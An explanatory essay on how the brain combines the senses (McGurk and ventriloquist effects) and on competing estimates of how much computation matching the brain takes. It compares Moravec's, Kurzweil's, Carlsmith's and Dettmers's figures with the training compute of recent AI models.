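# How Much Computation the Brain Spends on Combining the Senses, and What It Implies for Machine Intelligence

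## What combining the senses means and how computation is counted

In multisensory integration, the brain combines signals from two or more senses into a single estimate or percept. This lets a driver connect a honk with the right car and a diner taste a strawberry as one thing rather than as a sweetness plus a smell. Psychologists have studied multisensory integration since the nineteenth century. It also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because people who compare computers with brains want to know how much computation it takes.

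A guest at a party may be trying to follow one friend while several other people talk. The guest hears the friend's words mixed with everyone else's and can tell roughly where they come from. Sight gives the friend's position much more exactly and also shows the lips and jaw moving. Touch may add the feel of a hand on the arm. These signals aren't labeled by source, so the guest's brain has to match them. They match in place if the voice comes from roughly where the mouth is; in time if the voice gets louder as the mouth opens; and in meaning if the lips close when the guest hears a "b", or if the words suit the person who seems to be speaking.

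Seeing a speaker's face makes speech in noise much easier to understand. Rennig and Beauchamp (2021), in *Intelligibility of audiovisual sentences drives multivoxel response patterns*, played short English sentences, some masked by noise, to 22 people in a brain scanner. People reported understanding at least one word in 53% of the noisy sentences from sound alone, and in 80% when they could also see the speaker's face. The face therefore added 27 percentage points to the score for noisy sound, although silent video alone scored only 7%. People rated their own understanding, and a single word counted as success, so these percentages overstate how much people understood. The review *Lip-Reading* reports that people who can see the lips tolerate another 4 to 6 dB of noise with no loss of performance.

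Lip-reading is only part of how seeing a talker's face helps a listener. In *Assessing Visual Contributions to the Perception of Speech in Noise*, Alampounti, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 37 young adults listen to three people talking at once, follow whichever talker mentioned a dog, and report the colour and the object in that talker's sentence. In one version, the video froze exactly when the colour and the object came up, so listeners couldn't lip-read those words. They still did better than with a still photograph, though not as well as with the full video. A moving face probably helps a listener pick one voice out of the mixture and stay with it, even after the face has stopped moving.

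### The basic terms

A modality is one sense, such as vision, hearing, touch, taste or smell. Researchers usually also include the vestibular sense, which registers balance and head motion. Unisensory processing uses only one modality. Multisensory processing is any processing in which signals from one modality affect how the brain handles signals from another. Integration is a narrower term for combining those signals into a single estimate or percept.

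At the level of single neurons there is a simple test. A researcher records how fast a neuron fires in response to a sound (*R*<sub>A</sub>), to a light (*R*<sub>V</sub>) and to both together (*R*<sub>AV</sub>), and then works out how far the joint response departs from the sum of the separate ones:

100 × (*R*<sub>AV</sub> − (*R*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>V</sub>)) / (*R*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>V</sub>)

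Suppose a neuron fires 4 times a second for the sound, 6 for the light and 15 for the pair. Its joint response is 50% above the sum of 10, so it scores +50%, and researchers call it supra-additive. A neuron with a negative score is sub-additive. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) recounts that Meredith and Stein applied this test to cats in 1986 and found very few neurons whose joint response exactly equalled the sum. A departure in either direction is evidence that the two streams interact, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

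Ghosh and Butler also warn that integration "is not any single computation". When a person moves through a room, vision mainly supplies position and velocity, while the vestibular sense supplies velocity and acceleration, so their information overlaps only in part. Sound and touch interact when people judge frequency, but experiments have not found the same for loudness or duration. There may therefore be no single operation whose computation can be counted. Another complication is that multisensory effects appear even in the primary sensory areas, the first parts of the cortex to process sight, sound and touch, which textbooks traditionally assign to one sense each.

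### Integration happens without our choosing it

The best-known demonstration that the brain combines sight and sound dates from 1975, when the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald were preparing videotapes for a study of infants. Some of the tapes paired a voice repeating one syllable with a face mouthing another. In *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, MacDonald (2017) recalls that these tapes sounded wrong, and that both men assumed the technicians had made a mistake in the dubbing. When McGurk listened with his eyes closed and then with them open, it became clear that the soundtrack was fine and that what they heard depended on whether they were looking at the face.

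McGurk and MacDonald (1976) reported in *Hearing lips and seeing voices* that adults who heard "ba" while watching lips form "ga" said they heard "da", a syllable present in neither the sound nor the picture. With the soundtrack alone, the same people identified the syllables correctly. Tiippana (2014), in *What is the McGurk effect?*, defines the effect as a change in the category of the sound a person hears, caused by mismatched visual speech. MacDonald recalls that people continued to experience the illusion after he and McGurk had pointed it out to them.

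Not everyone experiences the McGurk illusion, however. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, tested 307 people on nine recordings. The illusion occurred on 48% of trials among the Chinese participants and 44% among the Americans. Some people never had it and others had it every time. The recordings varied almost as much, with the weakest producing the illusion on 14% of trials and the strongest on 83%. The popular claim that everyone involuntarily combines lip movements with the voice is therefore too strong, although people who are prone to the illusion can't switch it off by knowing about it.

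When a ventriloquist speaks with still lips and moves a puppet's mouth, the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet. *The Ventriloquist Illusion as a Tool to Study Multisensory Processing* (Bruns, 2019) describes the usual way to study this ventriloquist effect in the laboratory. A person sees a flash in one place, hears a tone from another at the same moment, and then points to where the tone came from. People typically point too close to the flash.

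Delong, Aller and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Flashes Alter Perceived Sound Location*, extended this work to flashes that people did not see. They showed a faint flash to one eye and a bright, shifting pattern to the other, which tends to keep the flash out of awareness, and set the brightness so that participants would miss the flash on about 60% of trials. The unseen flashes still pulled the apparent position of the sound towards them, though less strongly than seen flashes did. This happened even in people who did no better than chance at saying whether the flash had been high or low. People can't choose to take account of a flash they don't know about, so this is good evidence that at least some integration is involuntary.

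Awareness and motive have some influence. Delong and colleagues note from earlier work that the McGurk effect, unlike a flash's effect on where a sound seems to come from, disappears when the same kind of suppression keeps the face out of awareness. Bruns describes an experiment in which promising people more money for accurate answers reduced the ventriloquist effect but did not improve their accuracy with sounds alone.

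The rules for matching sight and sound are also loose. According to *Speech Cues Contribute to Audiovisual Spatial Integration*, integration generally becomes less likely as sight and sound move apart in place and time, yet the McGurk effect still occurs when the face and the voice are far apart. Place seems to matter less for identifying a syllable than for locating a sound.

Four parts of the brain come up again and again in this research:

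- The superior colliculus, a small structure in the midbrain, combines sight, sound and touch to turn the eyes and head towards an event.
- The superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, combines faces with voices.
- The parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, combines estimates of where things are.
- The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, combines taste, smell and the feel of food into flavour.

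In Rennig and Beauchamp's scans, when a listener understood a noisy sentence with the help of the face, the pattern of activity in and around the superior temporal sulcus was nearly the same as for a perfectly clear sentence. When the listener failed to understand, the pattern resembled the one for silent video, although the noisy sentences were physically very similar in both cases. Other regions probably contribute too, since disrupting this one with magnetic pulses in an earlier experiment worsened listeners' performance by only one or two decibels.

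### How to count computation

The standard unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The fullest discussion of the unit as applied to brains is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

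Some researchers count bits per second instead. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so this unit measures information flow rather than arithmetic. Carlsmith's survey of earlier work includes one such estimate, about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second for the whole brain. He did not investigate how such units compare with FLOP/s. The conversion is not fixed, because it depends on how precise the numbers are and what the machine is doing with them. Similar figures in the two units may therefore not be comparable.

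Running compute is the FLOP/s that a system needs while it is working, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into its learning. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one image, and it took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, a billion times as many. A processor that performs 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, with no time lost, would take a ten-thousandth of a second to classify an image and roughly 28 hours to do the training. A FLOP/s figure for the brain measures running compute. It includes the computation an adult's brain does while following a conversation at a party, but not the computation needed to train a machine to do the same.

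The other distinction is between hardware, the physical machine, and software, which here includes trained networks as well as handwritten code. Having enough hardware doesn't give you the software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Researchers were held back by not knowing what the neurons were doing, and it is hard to believe that they lacked the computing power to simulate 302 of them.

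Even for hardware, FLOP/s is only one of several quantities that matter. A processor sits idle when it can't store the data it needs or fetch it in time. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication throughout, and he warns readers not to infer from his figures that any particular computer could match a person.

### What a FLOP/s figure claims

A natural objection to all this is that neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. They don't need to. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs and asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to reproduce that relation. In the ventriloquist experiment, the inputs are a flash and a noise in two different places and the output is the spot where a person points. A program that points to the same spots as people do has performed the task, even if nothing in anyone's head ever multiplied two numbers. (Whether the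 program would experience anything is a separate matter, and Carlsmith leaves it out of his definition of a task.)

Carlsmith explains the logic by imagining that you want to build a brick bridge, but the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks it would take to do the steel's job, and you might conclude that 100,000 are enough. That wouldn't tell you the minimum, because a better design might use far fewer, and it wouldn't make much sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains. Similarly, when Carlsmith judges that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, he is estimating what would be enough for a computer, not how many such operations the brain performs.

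Carlsmith remarks that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough for a task than to show that it is necessary. Even if the brain uses an enormous amount of computation to combine the senses, the task might require less, so the brain's use alone would not show that intelligence is hard to build.

### The question and five answers to it

There are five views worth taking seriously on whether the computation the brain spends on combining the senses shows that human-level intelligence is harder to build than processor speeds suggest.

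1. Computing speed is the main limit, so once computers can perform as many operations per second as it takes to match the brain, human-level intelligence should not be far behind.
2. The brain computes far more than the usual estimates allow, because those estimates treat neurons and synapses as simpler than they are, and machines therefore have further to go than the comparison of speeds implies.
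3. Combining the senses is a cheap computation, little more than an average that gives extra weight to the steadier sense, and it adds almost nothing to the total.
4. Combining the senses is hard in principle, because working out which signals belong together is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer.
5. Machines lack sensory experience, not speed, and faster processors will not make up for never having seen, heard and handled the world.

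## The view that computing speed is the main limit

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to this view through his work on computer vision. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the mainframe he used in the early 1970s was far too slow even to judge depth in real time by comparing pictures taken from different positions, roughly as a pair of eyes does. He decided that progress in artificial intelligence depended on faster computers. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed major theoretical breakthroughs instead.

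His best argument concerns the senses. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Moravec allows that a slow computer might seem to be enough for reasoning, but he calls the idea "preposterous for sensing". Ears and eyes take in megabytes of raw data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses against the data to make anything of it. People can do logic slowly on paper, but nobody can catch a ball slowly. (The contrast between easy reasoning and hard perception now goes by the name of Moravec's paradox.)

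In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also argues from history that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Until about 1990, the computers that AI researchers used were stuck at around a million instructions per second. By the middle of the decade, expensive workstations could do 100 million, and robots began to succeed at things that had been out of the question, such as driving long distances fast. The link makes sense, because a researcher who waits a week for each result can't try many ideas, so slow hardware also slows the search for better software.

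The evidence since then has mostly supported his view. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of running statistics from the research institute Epoch AI, developers have consistently built better systems by training them with more computation. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

### Moravec's retina estimate

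To predict a date from this view, Moravec had to know how fast a computer would need to be. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and programmers had already written robot-vision software for similar jobs.

The retina has about 100 million neurons, and its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image and indicates differences in brightness across space or time, which is to say edges and movement. Moravec reckons that the retina gets through about ten of these million-point images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate frames apart. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So a computer doing the retina's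 job needs

10<sup>6</sup> image points × 10 updates per second × 100 instructions = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second.

The next step is to scale up to the whole brain. In a later version that the Foresight Institute quotes, Moravec does it by weight. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much:

10<sup>9</sup> × 75,000 = 7.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

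These are computer instructions, not FLOP, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to matter much.

The scaling step matters much more. Moravec recounts that his first figure, from the 1970s, was 10<sup>12</sup>, which he got by counting switching events in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain are much bigger than the retina's, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. Carlsmith notes that the researcher Anders Sandberg objected to using volume, because the retina's tissue is structured differently from the rest of the brain's, and preferred to count neurons. The weight of the retina is also uncertain. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina.

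Moravec's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second assumes efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons without copying any of them, just as an edge detector does the job of a patch of retina. He concedes that it is probably too low for simulating every neuron. Shared among 100 billion neurons, it gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, and a single neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. In his Edge essay he accepts that copying the brain in finer detail would take more computing power, "maybe a lot".

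Moravec never estimates how much computation it takes to combine the senses. He doesn't have to, because he assumes that neurons throughout the brain do about as much computation as those in the visual system, so a gram of tissue that matches voices to faces needs the same computation as a gram that finds edges. If he is right, his total already includes multisensory integration. If combining the senses takes much more computation per gram than finding edges does, his total is too low, and studying the retina would not reveal the error.

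### Kurzweil's estimate and others like it

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the same total by starting from hearing. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had built software that copies parts of the human auditory system. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil describes it as a detailed model of about 15 brain regions, which its makers had checked against human hearing tests and found reasonably accurate. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil assumed that locating sounds as well as people do would take about 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second, and that the part of the brain responsible makes up about 0.1% of the whole. Multiplying by 1,000 to cover the whole brain gives 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second.

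Other tasks lead to different numbers, so the agreement between the eye and the ear does not confirm the estimate. Carlsmith lists two estimates from the engineer Eric Drexler, for transcribing speech and for translating text, and adds his own for classifying pictures.

| Task | Computation per second | Assumed share of the brain | Result for the whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges and movement (Moravec) | 10<sup>9</sup> | about 1/100,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
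| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.1% | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | 10<sup>9</sup> | more than 0.1% | 10<sup>12</sup> or less |
| Translating a sentence each second (Drexler) | 10<sup>11</sup> | 1% | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Classifying pictures (Carlsmith's middle case) | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> |

The results differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so the agreement between Moravec and Kurzweil is probably partly luck. The share of the brain is also the least certain number in each row, and any error in it throws off the total by the same factor. If locating sounds took up 1% of the brain instead of 0.1%, Kurzweil's method would give 10<sup>13</sup>. None of the five tasks requires two senses at once.

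### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's report is the most careful attempt to combine this evidence. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, and he trusts the mechanistic one most.

A mechanistic estimate adds up the computation done by the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, joined by 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Carlsmith thinks it most plausible that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which means that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals arrive at synapses each second. At the low end he allows one FLOP per signal, enough for a single addition or multiplication. At the high end he allows 100, to cover more complicated synapses and some theories of how they learn. This gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>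 FLOP/s. Modelling when each neuron fires adds about the same amount again, since the simple models he considers need between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron. He doubts that the brain's other means of signalling, such as chemicals that drift through the tissue, would add much, because most of them are slower or less precise.

This range could be too low if single neurons do more than simple models allow, which the next section discusses. Carlsmith finds the reasons for thinking it too high more persuasive. One of them is a comparison with the V100, a chip widely used in AI, which has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and runs at about 10<sup>9</sup> clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so that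 estimate would be 200,000 times too high. People who estimate the brain's computation by counting synapses may be making the same mistake. Carlsmith adds that their estimates could also be too low if their models leave out something the brain needs.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations are functional estimates, the second method. Carlsmith's uses EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do and needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. In his middle case, he multiplies this by 100 because the network still falls short of human vision, and assumes that it does the work of 1% of the visual cortex. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, depending on how many neurons the visual cortex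 has. Other assumptions give estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so Carlsmith calculates that a perfect computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain may not compute by anything like ordinary arithmetic, but several of the experts he spoke to were confident that it takes far less.

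The fourth method, which Carlsmith mentions but does not vet, is to estimate the brain's computing speed from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on AI forecasting, estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross each second, applied the usual ratio of such crossings to FLOP in a handful of computers, and arrived at roughly 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. No one knows whether the ratio is similar in brains, and AI Impacts did not look into it.

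Carlsmith considers 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the brain. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at less than 10%. AI Impacts found that published estimates ranged more widely, from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup>, but these included estimates for emulating the brain in fine detail, and it warned that some did not look credible.

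### Why Carlsmith distrusts scaling up from vision

The retina does more than Moravec counted in his estimate. Carlsmith points out that it also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to the light and helps to suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Newer models that try to predict exactly when the retina's output cells will fire need far more computation than edge detection. Carlsmith extrapolates from two such neural networks, one fitted to salamander cells and the other to primate cells, and gets 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for a single retina, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these results to the whole brain by weight, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use gives estimates from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

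Carlsmith gives these results little weight, with good reason. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be so big, and predicting each pulse may be much harder than performing the task the pulses serve. The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, specialises in one set of tasks, and has to fit inside the eye and let light through. Signals also pass through it mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex has far more feedback. Moravec answers that animals depend so heavily on sight that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, in which case his method would overestimate the brain's computation. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they had some sympathy for scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

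It isn't clear what the visual cortex is doing, though it looks like a better sample. Activity in a mouse's primary visual cortex reflects the animal's movements, and the same picture produces different activity there depending on where in a virtual maze the mouse thinks it is. In one study of 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the cells. If so much of the activity is related to something other than the picture, a network that only labels pictures can't be doing everything the area does. Carlsmith asks, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" and calls his own percentages "very made-up".

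Functional estimates work best if the brain consists of separate parts with separate jobs, because an engineer can then estimate the computation one part does and scale up to the whole brain. Where the brain combines signals about movement and position with signals from the eyes, an estimate for "vision" may leave out most of what the tissue does.

### How the view has fared

If speed is the main limit, human-level intelligence should follow fairly soon after computers exceed the brain's computing speed. Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In the mid-1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second by 2020 or 2030. By 2020, a V100 chip at about that price could perform up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, though it was only one part of a computer and rarely reached its top speed. The most powerful supercomputer of the time, Fugaku in Japan, performed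 about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. Neither machine had software with human-level intelligence.

Today's machines are much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at the precision AI developers typically use, so on paper the site exceeds 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought very likely to be enough. If he is right, the site is fast enough to *run* a program as capable as a brain, provided that memory and communication keep up.

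Training takes far more computation than running, however, and Carlsmith cautions that his figures don't measure how hard it is to create the right software. One rough test is to compare the computation developers have used for training with the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. A brain learns while it runs, so its running compute over thirty years can stand in for training compute. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, which at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s comes to about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

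Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. Epoch AI's largest figure for any training run is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. The table compares both with thirty years of brain activity at different speeds.

| If matching the brain takes | Thirty years come to | GPT-4's training was | Grok 4's training was |
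|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | a fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | about 1/50,000 as much | about 1/2,000 as much |

The training figures are estimates. Epoch rates the GPT-4 figure as low-precision, and when it infers training compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives no figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest runs have very likely grown since Grok 4. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run one year later would have used about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to check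 this.

The simplest form of the view fails despite this uncertainty. GPT-4 and Grok 4 knew far more facts than any person, but neither could do everything that a competent thirty-year-old can do at a desk, let alone away from one. A lack of computation alone could explain why Grok 4 fell short only if the brain were worth at least 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a little above Carlsmith's plausible range. Otherwise, the software got less out of each FLOP than the brain does, or it lacked something that more computation doesn't supply. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

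There is separate evidence that software matters a great deal. In an analysis of OpenAI's later models, Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI gave Grok 4 more training data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's. The comparison shows that two developers can get quite different value from similar amounts of computation, though not that scale has stopped helping, since a threefold difference is small beside the factors of a thousand in this debate.

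### How its defenders can answer

Moravec thought AI research would have to wait until computers about as powerful as the brain were cheap, not just until one existed. He believed the best supercomputers of 1998 were already close to that power, but he expected their owners to keep using them for physics, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He later estimated that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's power by about 2030, so his deadline has not passed.

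He also foresaw that training the software would take more computation than running it. He imagined factories with supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, where people would train the software once and then copy it into any number of cheaper machines. This is close to how companies now produce language models. His figure of 10<sup>14</sup> therefore estimated only the compute needed to run the software, and he did not expect passing it to be enough.

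A defender can also say that thirty years is the wrong comparison, because evolution shaped the baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a developer who starts from random numbers may have to repeat some of that work. This has some merit, but Moravec himself points out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so evolution can't have specified the connections one by one. It could pass on a layout and a good way of learning. A good way of learning is software, so the argument returns to McCarthy's missing Einsteins.

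The reply that best fits recent events is that computing power also helps produce better software. Epoch says that GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5, but this counts only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5's total was probably higher once OpenAI's experiments are included, because the company's projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Transformer likewise describes developers using large amounts of computation to compare training recipes. If better methods come mainly from running more experiments, hardware still determines the pace of progress, though indirectly.

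In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil responds to the objection that fast hardware without the right software is just "an extremely fast calculator". He argues that brain scanning and models of neurons are also improving exponentially, so neuroscience will provide the knowledge needed to write the software in time. This is the weakest of the replies. A complete wiring diagram was not enough for biologists to simulate even the roundworm, and the methods behind GPT-4 and its successors came much more from experiments on computers than from brain scans.

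The more modest claim that hardware is necessary and largely sets the pace of progress still holds. Where speed is the limit, even a very large error about how much computation the brain does, including what it spends on combining the senses, would change the date when machines match it by only a few years. Suppose Moravec's assumption is wrong and combining the senses means that matching the brain takes ten times as much computation as Carlsmith thinks. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would make up the difference in about 17 months. If matching the brain took 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, a training run equal to thirty years of its activity would be about 1,900 times the size of Grok 4's, and at the same rate of growth developers would reach that size less than five years after Grok 4. Epoch expects the trends to continue through 2030.

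## The view that the brain computes far more than the usual estimates

Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s depends on how much computation a single neuron does. In the simplest model, the point neuron, every incoming signal adds to or subtracts from one running total, and the cell fires when the total passes a threshold. This model ignores the cell's shape. A neuron in the cortex receives most of its signals on its dendrites, branching fibres that hold thousands of synapses. When enough neighbouring synapses are active together, a branch can produce an electrical pulse, called a dendritic spike, whether or not the whole cell fires. Some researchers conclude that the usual totals miss most of the brain's computation.

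Dendrites can compute functions that a point neuron can't, such as exclusive-or (XOR), which means responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A point neuron can't do this because if either input alone takes the total past the threshold, both together will too. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which certain calcium channels allow dendrites to compute XOR. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, models of one type of human neuron can produce about 25 separate dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 for the same type of cell in a rat.

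Richer behaviour doesn't have to take much more computation, though. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that in 2003 Poirazi and Mel represented a pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex, as a two-layer network, with one layer for the branches and one for the cell body. If such a cell has 10,000 synapses on 25 branches, a computer can add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the 25 results, which takes barely more arithmetic than simulating a point neuron. For the brain's total to be much higher, each neuron would have to do far more than this.

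### Dettmers's estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, that the brain computes far more than the usual estimates. He compared a neuron with a convolutional network, which recognises pictures by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, across them and multiplying and adding at each position. In his comparison, synapses act as the network's weights, dendrites act as its filters, and a dendritic spike resembles a step in which one strong response overrides its neighbours. He concluded that a single neuron is like an entire convolutional network.

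His estimate for the whole brain is a product:

8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (50 × 5 × 5) = 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s

- There are 86 billion neurons, or 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup>.
- The computer updates each neuron 200 times a second. Dettmers gives 200 as the average neuron's firing rate.
- Each neuron has 10,000 synapses, and the computer considers each one at five recent moments, because electrical charge lingers in the cell.
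- Each neuron has 50 dendrites with five branches apiece, and the computer considers these at five recent moments as well.

Dettmers chose five moments based on findings from psychology. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

He regarded the result as a lower bound because it leaves out learning, signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, the chemistry by which proteins process information, changes in gene activity, and the brain's non-neuronal glial cells. The fastest computer he considered reached 5.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s in practice, which was nearly two million times too slow. He thought a runaway growth of machine intelligence was unlikely this century.

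Dettmers also argued that machines can't get by with much less computation. Brains use so much energy that evolution should have removed whatever they could do without, and he called it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms from people who don't yet know how the brain learns. He didn't accept that picture-labelling programs had already matched human vision. Someone who gets off a train and sees a distant figure waving has to work out whether it is the friend who promised to be there, and labelling the figure "person" doesn't help.

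### Where the multiplication goes wrong

In *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the brackets shouldn't be multiplied together. Dettmers's formula pairs every synapse with every branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A synapse may still affect distant branches, but a computer can add up the activity on each branch and pass on the total. That takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250, or roughly 240 times fewer.

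Byrnes objects to the two fives for the same reason. Multiplying them assumes that the computer considers every pairing of a synapse's last five moments with a branch's last five. A program could instead store the neuron's current state and update it, as a bank keeps a balance instead of adding up every past payment. Most synapses have also been silent for the last few hundred milliseconds, which lowers the figure by about another factor of ten. Altogether, Byrnes gets a figure about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He asks readers not to treat it as his own estimate, because he was only pointing out a flaw, and he defers to Carlsmith on the actual number.

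In December 2025 Byrnes added a note to his post. It says that he no longer endorses many details of the opening, which discussed how much computing power brain-like programs need, but that he is more confident than ever in his criticism of the calculation. He is right about the arithmetic, because even someone who believes that dendrites are very important has no reason to multiply synapses by branches.

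Dettmers's timing is also inconsistent. His five moments are video frames, which come 30 times a second, but he updates each neuron 200 times a second. Five updates at that rate cover 25 milliseconds, not the 80 to 200 he meant to cover.

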